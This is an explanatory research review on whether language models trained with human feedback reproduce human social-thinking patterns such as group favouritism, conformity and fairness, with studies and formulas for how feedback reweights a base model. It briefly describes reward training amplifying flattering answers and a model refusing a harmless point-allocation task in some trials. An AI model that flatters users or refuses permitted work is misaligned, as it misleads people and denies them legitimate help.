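# Whether language models trained with human feedback reproduce recurring patterns of human social cognition

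## What does it mean for a trained model to reproduce human social thinking?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make it work as an assistant. Because people supplied both the writing and the ratings, the model may reproduce some of the ways people usually think about one another. Psychologists use the term "social cognition" for how people perceive, judge, remember and explain themselves and others.

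Human social thinking has recurring patterns. For example, a sports fan forgives a foul by her own team that she would condemn in the other. A committee member with doubts votes with everyone else. A man who kept the larger share of a joint fee justifies it by saying he did most of the work. Psychologists have measured versions of all three patterns, and we need such measurements of people to judge whether a model resembles them.

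Researchers usually measure group favouritism with the minimal group experiment, in which they sort people into groups on some trivial basis and then let them divide money. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, ran a version with 1,850 people, grouped by a colour identification task. Participants repeatedly chose between keeping more for themselves and giving up a little so that another player gained. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the same group. Favouritism appeared in every country, though its size varied a good deal.

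In the classic test of conformity, from the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line after several of his accomplices had all named the same wrong answer. People gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the test in Bern with 210 participants, who gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, and 25% of the time when correct answers earned money.

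Flattering accounts of oneself are harder to measure, but one way is to compare what people remember doing with what they did. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) had people split money with strangers and later paid them to recall accurately how much they had given. Across five experiments with 3,190 participants, people tended to remember being more generous than they were. The error came mainly from those who had given less than they considered fair, and it disappeared when the experimenters chose the split, so participants weren't responsible for it.

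### Describing, writing and choosing

A model can "reproduce" one of these patterns in three senses. It can describe the pattern, as when a user asks what happens in a minimal group experiment and the model gives the textbook answer. It can write texts that contain the pattern, such as a story in which the home side is decent and the visitors behave badly. Or its own choices can follow the pattern, as when it distributes points and gives more to its own group. People often confuse these claims, and group favouritism shows why they should not.

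A model can reproduce a human social bias in what it writes. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could simply continue the phrase, all but four wrote more positively about "we", and all but six wrote more negatively about "they". The models showing both tendencies include the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Hu and colleagues did not ask it to explain favouritism, but a model of that size and age can barely sustain an exchange of questions and answers, let alone follow the rules of an allocation game. It shows these tendencies in its writing because they are common in text.

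To test how group labels affect a model's choices, Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put copies of a model into small societies with arbitrary labels such as Blue and Gold. Each copy was asked to divide ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. On gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the label alone produced a gap of 6.23 points in favour of the model's own group when the model could not keep points for itself. The gap shrank to 1.84 when it could.

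Three of the strongest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, split the points evenly instead. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. Chen did not test whether these models could explain in-group favouritism, but the minimal group experiment is standard textbook material that any current assistant can describe. So a model can describe the pattern and still not act on it in that setting. But when Chen gave Astra an invented history in which each group had favoured its own members, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points.

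A model's choices can also follow the pattern while its words give no sign of it. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026), twenty agents took turns complimenting, criticising, gossiping about or cooperating with one another for 500 turns. When group labels were visible, agents from all six model families treated their own group better, but the overall mix of actions showed no rise in hostile ones. The favouritism was entirely in who received which action, so an auditor counting compliments and criticisms would have missed it. Chen found that after a change of group, several models kept saying they preferred the old group while giving their points to members of the new one.

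Describing and choosing can also influence each other, because the training text contains accounts of the experiments that researchers run on models. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave models a text version of Asch's line task, both as a routine exercise and with a prompt that named the Asch experiment. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority in the routine version. When the prompt named the experiment, it did so 83.3% of the time, often after stating the right answer. Naming the experiment had little effect on two Llama models, from Meta. Bose leaves open whether gpt-oss-120B was enacting a famous result or took the name as an instruction to conform. Either way, a test that reveals which experiment it is based on cannot show that a model has a standing tendency to follow majorities.

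Even when models' choices follow a human pattern, they may match only its direction. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a unanimous wrong answer from seven peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when they shared the model's group and 7.6% when they belonged to another. In the human study used as the template, the figures were 32%, 58% and 8%. The order is the same, but sharing a group with the peers increased conformity far less in the models. When a single dissenter gives the right answer, most people stop following the majority, but a dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference to the models.

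Researchers have studied why models behave in these ways much less than whether they do. Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Social Science of Large Language Models*, reviewed 270 studies and found a lack of research on mechanisms. Any explanation of the mechanisms has to begin with how developers make a model.

### From predicted text to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer breaks a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model can learn that football fans are unfair to rivals without being told so, because capturing this pattern helps it predict fan forums, and training favours better predictions. The result is a base model, which continues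 text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as though continuing an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model sees instructions paired with example answers and learns to imitate the answers through the same token-by-token prediction as before. In doing so, it picks up the manner of an assistant, along with whatever social habits the example answers contain.

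Imitation needs someone to write a good answer, and comparing two answers is much easier. Developers therefore show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict these verdicts by giving each answer a score. In the usual set-up, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,A) − r(x,B)]))

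Here x is the prompt and r(x,A) is the score of answer A. The reward model is normally a language model with a new final layer that outputs a number. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model keeps some of the leanings of the model it started from.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them in place of a human rater, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the assistant close to the model it started from. Without it, the assistant would drift into strange text that scores well, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those the raters saw. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more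 probable relative to the rejected one. The term preference optimisation covers both methods, and post-training covers all training after pretraining.

### What feedback does to the base model

The effect of the penalty has an exact form. Write base(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and tuned(y|x) for the probability after training. (In practice the starting model has usually been through SFT already.) RLHF looks for the tuned model that maximises

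average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another: the average of log[tuned(y|x) / base(y|x)] over the tuned model's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Collecting both terms under one average turns the expression into −β times the average of log[tuned(y|x) / (base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β))]. Apart from a constant, that is −β times the divergence between the tuned model and a rescaled version of base × exp(r/β). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best tuned model is therefore

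tuned(y|x) = base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Christian and colleagues give the same result with β defined the other way up, as a multiplier on the reward.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a mediocre poem. The starting model gives a candid answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores flattery one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, so the flattering answer appears 45% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the candid answer almost never appears.

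Feedback reweights the answers the starting model already gives. An answer that had zero probability before feedback still has zero probability afterward. If two answers earn equal reward, their relative odds do not change, so any slant that raters neither notice nor mind carries over from earlier training. If raters prefer one kind of answer even slightly, the exponential weighting of reward can magnify that preference. Typicality bias, a preference for familiar text when quality is equal, would work this way.

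Reweighting can have large effects, however. A base model gives at least a small probability to almost any text, so a large enough reward can make a rare reply the standard one. The formula also describes an ideal end point. Real training does not reach it, and because all answers share the same parameters, rewarding one kind of answer can change the model's behaviour on prompts that no rater saw.

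Human ratings also don't supply all the feedback. Developers use verdicts from another model, which often compares answers against written principles, and they train on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. If training keeps the same penalty, the formula still holds, but r no longer represents human preferences. "RLHF-trained" therefore describes only part of how a current assistant is trained. If an assistant is more agreeable or less partisan than its base model, that alone does not show that human raters made it so.

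### The written record and what people do

Pretraining fits a model to text, which is not the same as human behaviour. Hu and colleagues also ran their test on human sentences from four web collections of the kind developers use for pretraining. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and 44 of the models were statistically indistinguishable from that human average. This is good evidence that the models write about groups as people do on the web, but it does not show how those people would divide ten points with a stranger.

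Written accounts of behaviour differ from actual behaviour partly because people write down what they find striking. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychology presents human nature, notes that in Asch's experiment roughly 68% of the answers given under group pressure were independent and a notable minority of participants never conformed. Yet accounts of the experiment tend to present it as a plain demonstration that people conform. A model trained on those accounts could describe the literature faithfully and still mislead readers about what most participants did on most trials.

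First-hand accounts have their own bias. Participants in a study by Carlson and colleagues misremembered how generous they had been within a single experiment, even though they were paid to recall it accurately. People who write memoirs and forum posts aren't paid for accuracy, and they have an audience to impress.

Training text over-represents people who are literate, write in English and spend time online. This skew matters because social behaviour varies between countries. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found stronger favouritism in more individualistic countries and in those with less effective governments. Many English-speaking countries are individualistic but have comparatively effective governments, and these two traits are linked to favouritism in opposite directions. We therefore can't tell from the skew in authorship alone whether the written record makes people look more or less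 partial to their own group than they are.

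## Which human social patterns show up in what models write and choose?

Researchers have tested models for group favouritism more than for any other social pattern, and they can compare the models' writing directly with people's. When Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from the models they tested, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". In human web text, the figures were 68% and 69%. The models' bias was therefore somewhat stronger on average than that of the web text, though most individual models were close to it.

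The comparison also depends on which human writing is used. Hu and colleagues also looked at real conversations between people and chatbots. The odds of a positive sentence in the users' own messages were 86% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 158% higher after "They are", according to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*. Compared with those users, the models favour "we" about as much and are less hostile to "they", so the bias in their writing can fairly be summarised as roughly equal to people's.

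Models with instruction training showed less of both tendencies, but they also saw a different prompt. Chat assistants tend to repeat themselves when asked only to finish "We are", so Hu and colleagues added sentences from a web collection as context. A few models could handle both prompts, and switching between them raised some results and lowered others. Three pairs of model families that match in size but differ in instruction training give a better comparison. The trained versions wrote less negatively about "they" and favoured "we" about as much as before. These trained models learned by imitating example answers (SFT), without any ratings, so the comparison can't support Tech Policy Press's claim that human feedback made consumer chatbots less hostile.

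Changing the training text changes how strongly a model favors "we" over "they". Hu and colleagues trained several small models further on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are". Afterward, they were 361% higher. The odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher after "They are" than after "We are" before the training, and 550% higher afterward. Hu and colleagues then removed the tweets' positive sentences about "we" and negative sentences about "they" and trained GPT-2 on the rest. Its bias was similar to or lower than the original model's.

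### Favouring one's own group

In the original minimal group experiments, people divided points between two other people. Bose puts the usual human gap between in-group and out-group at about 35% of the points. On the same kind of task, most of the models that Chen tested favored their own group by more than that. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models gave their own group at least 3 more points out of every ten because of the label alone, and the median gap among them was about 6 points out of ten.

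Part of this exaggeration comes from the wording of the task. When Chen deleted one sentence, which told the agent it would receive nothing either way, the share of replies that gave all ten points to one side fell from over half to a quarter. Once agents could keep points, the median effect of the label dropped to about 2. Lee's minimal group experiment, which Chen cites, used a single allocation in which the agent gave up nothing, so its results probably overstate favouritism in the same way. The strongest models split the points evenly, which made them less partial than people.

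The agents' choices depend more on what they have seen others do than on the group label. Chen gave the agents invented ten-round histories and then let them divide points, with the option of keeping some. After a history of even splits, no model favoured its own group by more than 1.6 points. After a history in which the agent's own group had favoured the other side, every model also favoured the other side, by 0.8 to 9 points. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed and have no fixed loyalty. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's human participants, by contrast, favoured their own group without being shown any history.

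Several finer details of human group behaviour are also missing. People tend to judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider for the same behaviour, which psychologists call the black sheep effect. Chen's agents did not show this effect. On the older and smaller models and on o3, a cheater from the agent's own group received 1 to 4.3 points more than an equally guilty outsider. Social identity theory, the standard account of group favouritism, also predicts that people will move to a better-off group when they can. Chen made 2,304 free offers to change group, and eight of the fifteen models accepted none of them. Some human patterns did appear. For example, when a member of the group cheated, agents on fourteen of the fifteen models almost always gave up a point to disavow the cheater.

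Lee found favouritism in trust as well. Each agent held a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. When the prompts showed group labels, agents on every model came to trust their own group more, by an average of 0.014 on OLMo and 0.1 on Qwen3. Trust in the two groups did not differ when the prompts hid the labels. Qwen3's agents complimented and cooperated with their own group more, and responded neutrally to outsiders far more often. A shortage of cooperative moves did not increase the bias on any model, although a well-known theory of human conflict predicts that competition for resources increases hostility.

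Lee calls the result human-like, but the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether the trust gap is larger or smaller than a human one. The size of the gap also depends on the simulation's design. Agents saw their own trust scores in the prompt, and friendly acts raised trust on both sides, so a small preference could accumulate over 500 turns. All six models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

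A model's "own group" depends mostly on the identity its prompt gives it, so it is easier to change than a person's. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received false information about which model family they and their partners belonged to. The group effect followed the stated family rather than the true one. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and her team found a similar dependence when they asked chatbots to pair company and model names with pleasant or unpleasant words. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*, the chatbots matched words like "peace" with their own names and "war" with competitors. The preference disappeared when the team used a version of the model without the line stating what it was, and returned when they added the line. Dong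 et al. (2026) used this dependence to reduce bias by prompting models to adopt the identity of the group they had disfavoured.

Some models also refuse the task. In Bose's minimal group test, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between groups named after the painters Klee and Kandinsky in 14.4% of routine trials and 23.8% of trials where the prompt named the experiment. Adding a one-sentence personality description, whether agreeable or disagreeable, cut refusals below 5%. When the prompt named the experiment and the model answered, its favouritism came to about 22% of the points, compared with 35% for humans. This figure excludes refusals, and nobody knows how the model would have divided the points in those trials.

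### Going along with the majority

Models conform much less than people do. Soffer and colleagues tested conformity on nine tasks, from a text version of Asch's line test to science questions and logic puzzles. They defined the groups by meaningless colours, by whether members were AI assistants or humans, or by model family. The table gives the share of trials in which people or models adopted the majority's wrong answer.

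| | No group labels | Majority from own group | Majority from other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 58% | 8% |
| Models, average of all three groupings | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Models, colour groups only | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Models, average, reasoning before answering | 6.7% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

The models conform to their own group much less than people do, but their conformity falls by almost the same proportion when the people agreeing are outsiders. It fell by 75% in people and by 68% in the models with colour groups. When the models reasoned first, the average group effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and only a slight effect of the colour groups remained. Most current assistants reason before they answer, so the last row probably describes them better.

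The models differ most from people in how they respond to dissent. In Asch's experiments, one accomplice who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, a correct dissenter could increase conformity. It rose to 21.4% when the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other, apparently because of who gave the right answer.

The models also went along with a wrong majority more often when it was made up of AI assistants (17.4% of the time) than when it was made up of humans (11.8%). The rate for humans did not differ reliably from the rate when participants had no labels, so humans were the only outsiders the models did not discount. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people, which also contributes to flattery of users, may keep the models from discounting humans. The models may instead assume that unlabelled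 participants are human.

All of these tests put one model in front of scripted peers. Groups of models that interact freely can also reach agreement. Dolan (2026) reports on research in which agents formed a consensus by adopting the popular view (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*). But it is hard to attribute agreement in such groups to conformity, because the members are often copies of one model and may share a preference from the start.

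In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twenty-four agents meet in random pairs and each propose one of ten names, with the aim of getting the whole group to settle on one. Human groups do this reliably through repeated local interaction. The models also reached agreement, but all the agents saw the names in the same order and tended to favour the same ones. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached it reliably. Some of what looked like social influence was therefore a shared starting preference.

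Group size also affects how models behave together. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can magnify or overturn a model's individual bias, or create a new one, and that these effects do not grow linearly with the number of agents. Testing a single model is therefore a poor way to predict how a thousand interacting copies will behave.

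### Fairness and trust

Economists measure generosity with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. People give away 28% on average, according to the human benchmark Bin Tareaf uses. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play the dictator. Most offered close to half. The exceptions, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, offered almost nothing.

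To compare the models with people, Cook and colleagues fitted a standard formula for dislike of inequality. If the dictator offers a share p of the pot, the value of that offer to the dictator is

value(p) = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The number α sets the penalty for keeping more than the other player, and β sets the penalty for keeping less. While the offer is below half the pot, raising it by one percentage point reduces the dictator's share by one point and the penalty by 2α points. The best offer is therefore an even split if α is above one half and zero if α is below it.

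The human estimate that Cook and colleagues cite is about 0.42, slightly below that threshold. Some people fall above the threshold and others below it, which helps explain why the average gift is neither zero nor half. Of the nine models the researchers could fit, eight had values between about 1.5 and 3.7, and Maverick's was about 0.17. Gemma 3 gave the same answer so consistently that they could not estimate a value for it. By this measure, most of the models show considerably more inequality aversion than people do.

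But this fairness is easily lost when the prompt changes. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% when the prompt asked it to advise the dictator and about 44% when the prompt asked it to play the dictator. Models also kept more when the prompt described the division as a currency exchange. The models choose more fairly than people, but they divide imaginary money and so lose nothing by being generous, whereas participants in laboratory experiments usually keep whatever they don't give away.

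Models match human behaviour less well in games with several rounds. In a public goods game, each of four players receives 20 points a round and decides how much to put into a common pool. Each point contributed returns 0.4 points to every player, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by holding back. People typically start by contributing about half and give less over time. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models started within the range counted as equivalent to people, but none ended where people do. A model may have picked up the typical opening move from published results, or half may just be a natural place to start. Either way, it does not learn from the other players' behaviour as people seem to.

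The same study shows that trivial details of a prompt can greatly change a result. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to exploit the other, Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt, and one model's rate of cooperation fell by 58 percentage points. Most changes of this kind had no detectable effect, but a researcher who tested only one version of the prompt couldn't tell whether their model was sensitive to them.

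When models judge whether to trust a person, they use much the same cues as people but apply them more rigidly. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) found that both models and people made more favourable decisions about someone described as competent and honest. The models' judgements were more extreme and more consistent. A simple theory of trust also explained far more of the variation in the models' decisions than in people's, because human judgements involve much that the theory leaves out.

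### Other cultures' morals and retold stories

Models can also show a human pattern in how they describe other people. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess how the average person in each of 48 nations would answer survey questions about moral values on a scale from one to five. They compared these guesses with the answers of 90,802 people. The survey covered six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

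Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To test whether using English caused the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. A questionnaire based on a rival theory of morality showed the same pattern across 63 countries.

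This looks like the human tendency to think better of groups like one's own. We can't say whether the models do it more or less than people, because the human data come from people in each country describing themselves. A comparison would need, for example, Americans' guesses about Moroccans. Uneven training data could also explain the pattern. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, notes that the estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, and a model trained on little text from a country will tend to fill the gap with information about other countries. The OpenAI models in the study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and newer ones may make smaller errors.

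Retelling a story shows which details a model keeps when it has to leave some out. Psychologists use transmission chains to study this in people. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. *From Storytelling to Facebook*, a typical study of this kind, recruited 1,080 people in the UK and arranged them in chains of three. Each story came in two versions that differed in a single detail. In one story about an outbreak of disease at a hospital, the more striking version blamed contact with contaminated faeces. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, any difference in how well the details survive must come from the details themselves.

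Experiments on cultural evolution have found that negative information survives better than positive, social information better than non-social, and details that fit a stereotype better than details that contradict it. When Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave language models such material to summarise, many of the same preferences appeared, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments. The review suggests that the preferences seen in the laboratory must also be present in the human writing on which the models trained.

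That inference is reasonable, but people and models may show the same pattern for different reasons. People retelling a story may drop a detail because they forgot it. A model writing a summary has the whole story in its prompt, so it must be selecting what seems worth repeating. The result supports the claim that models reproduce the human pattern in their writing. It shows the direction of the models' preferences, but not whether those preferences are stronger or weaker than people's.

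### Do models only recite famous experiments?

A model that behaves like a human participant might be repeating a published result, as gpt-oss-120B perhaps did when the prompt named Asch's experiment. An explanation from Phi 4, a Microsoft model, raises the same concern. When Cook and colleagues asked it to explain an offer of 40% in the dictator game, it replied that game theory research shows offers of 40 to 50% are commonly accepted. That finding comes from the more famous ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In the dictator game Phi 4 was playing, it would have kept the whole pot if the other player refused.

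One way to test whether a model is reciting a known experiment is to keep the experiment's structure and replace its contents. Bose rewrote Asch's line task with strings of invented symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B followed the wrong majority 46.2% of the time on the lines but only 3.8% of the time on the symbols, as one would expect if it remembered this particular experiment. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B's conformity fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. Without the sentence about harmony, it fell from 83.3% to 39.2%, so familiarity with the original task seems to explain some of this model's conformity too.

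A model can know how an experiment is supposed to turn out and apply that knowledge to fresh content, so testing it on new materials does not settle the question. Bose's test of framing is an example. In the classic version, people tend to choose a safe option when a problem describes outcomes as lives saved, and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as deaths. gpt-oss-120B showed almost no effect when the prompt didn't mention framing. When the prompt named the experiment, the model's choice of the safe option differed by 62 percentage points between the two descriptions, compared with about 50 in people, and the gap grew to 79 on a scenario Bose invented. The model can't have memorised a result for that scenario, but it may well have learned what a framing experiment should show. Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase from 62 to 79 may not replicate.

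A stricter test changes the payoffs so that the well-known behaviour becomes a mistake. Bin Tareaf modified an ultimatum game with a pot of 100 points, giving the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder who follows the incentive should now refuse anything below 40. Bin Tareaf showed each model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, and looked for the threshold at which it began to accept. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained in reasoning, had the threshold that the new payoff required. Two moved part of the way towards it and two moved in the wrong direction. Three never settled on a threshold, and one adopted the threshold usual among human players. Only that last model looks like a clear case of recitation. More often, models failed to respond sensibly to the incentives, which makes it hard to attribute their choices to either human fairness or a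 memory of it.

Chen's invented histories are the best evidence against recitation as a general explanation. The textbook result of a minimal group experiment is that people favour their own group. A model reciting that result would have favoured its own group whatever the history showed, but every model switched to favouring the other group when its own had favoured outsiders. The agents were responding to what the prompt told them about the others' behaviour. Chen did not run the experiment on people, so it is unknown whether they would switch as completely.

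Models also fail to show some human effects that must appear often in their training data. People often continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. In the experiments Bose uses as a benchmark, earlier spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was zero or close to it in every version of the test, including those that named the effect. But the task stated that the project had poor prospects, which may have made the sensible answer too obvious.

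In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), groups of agents advised on an international crisis. People given such a scenario tend to take deaths as a sign that the other side acted on purpose. The agents reacted very differently. In one representative group where the incident had caused deaths, every adviser began by stressing how uncertain the other side's intentions were.

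## Does post-training make models more or less like people?

Most of the models in these experiments were assistants, and many of them behaved differently from people. They conformed less and shared more than people did, and they failed to adjust to other players over repeated rounds. Post-training could have caused some of these differences. One way to test this is to give the same task to an assistant and its base model and see which behaves more like people.

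*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people using Psych-201, a dataset the researchers compiled from hundreds of behavioural experiments. It holds about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw and every response in order. In one experiment, people pressed one key for a real word ("seaplane") and another for an invented one ("bunkpunk"). The model reads the transcript, and the researchers record the probability it gave to each of the participant's responses.

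### How Psych-201 measures human-likeness

The score for each response is its negative log-likelihood:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual response)

A lower loss means a better prediction. Suppose a task has two options and 70% of people choose the first. A model that gives the first option a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 for each person who chooses it and 1.20 for each person who doesn't, which averages 0.61. A model that gives the first option a probability of 0.99 averages 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both options equal probability. So a model can identify the most popular choice and still score badly because it gives too little probability to the other option.

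Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were less human-like than their base models. They measured the gap in each experiment as Cohen's d, which is the difference in average loss divided by the typical spread of the losses, and then averaged across experiments. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

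These effects are small by the usual convention in psychology, which calls a d of 0.2 small. If the losses followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly drawn loss from the instruction-tuned model exceeded one from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison, across three model families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) and across sizes. The main results leave out the special formatting normally used for conversations with assistants, because assistants predicted people even worse with it.

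Overconfidence alone does not explain why post-trained models have a higher loss than their base models. To test this, Binz and colleagues counted how often the response a model rated most likely was the one the person gave. Overconfidence doesn't affect this measure, so the 99% model and the 70% model in the example would both score 70%. The post-trained models scored lower than their base models, so they must sometimes rank a different response as most likely. Overconfidence may still account for part of the gap in loss.

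The gap between assistants and their own base models has grown over successive generations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For instruction-tuned models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if newer assistants were just as human-like as older ones. The trend also comes from only one company's models, and outsiders can't check for it in assistants whose base models have never been released.

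### Describing the participant doesn't help

Researchers who use models in place of human participants often describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. Binz and colleagues tested whether such descriptions improve predictions. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The interviews had almost no effect (d = −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

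A description can change what a model does. In Bose's line task, a sentence about valuing group harmony made gpt-oss-120B conform more often. But a model that behaves differently when told it is a 35-year-old woman doesn't necessarily predict a particular 35-year-old woman any better. Descriptions may also be less useful with these transcripts than elsewhere, because by the middle of a session the model has already seen many of the participant's own choices, which probably predict the next one better than age or nationality does.

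### What happens on social tasks

Post-training made models less human-like in every domain, including economic games and moral judgement. The largest losses were in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites the shortcuts people use.

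Social tasks are a small part of Psych-201. Of the roughly 110 studies it adds to Psych-101, the researchers class seven as economic games and two as moral judgement. The games include repeated two-player games, a public goods game and a task in which people infer another player's intentions. None of the added studies is listed as a test of group favouritism, and the closest to a conformity test is a study of social influence in risky choices. The headline averages are therefore weak evidence of how post-training affects the social patterns this report covers.

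Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, focused on social tasks, comparing 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks each round. In the persuasion game, a seller knows whether a product is good and the buyer doesn't. The seller profits from every sale, so has a reason to lie, but over 20 rounds the buyer can learn whether to trust the seller. The researchers correlated the probability each model gave to accepting or refusing with what the person did.

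Base models predicted people better than post-trained models did in 213 of 235 comparisons. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation with human decisions in bargaining was typically 0.36 higher than the post-trained model's. Base models still predicted better when both models received plain text, and when both received the assistant's chat formatting. When both were told to predict what a human would do, base models won 105 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation and lost three.

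Post-trained models predicted people better when there was no history to take into account. The table gives the number of pairs in which each kind of model did better.

| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Price negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
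| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes models towards how people are supposed to behave. In games played once, people's choices were fairly close to what game theory recommends (a correlation of 0.62), and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to those recommendations than the base models' were. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, and the post-trained models predict too little of this. This fits Bin Tareaf's public goods game, where most models resembled people at the start but none did by the end.

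The human players in these games faced language models, although in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion the researchers didn't tell them so. People might be more or less likely to retaliate against another person. Many of the models in the 120 pairs are also closely related, so the 213 wins are not all independent evidence. But the advantage appeared in all 23 model families, so one developer's methods are unlikely to explain it.

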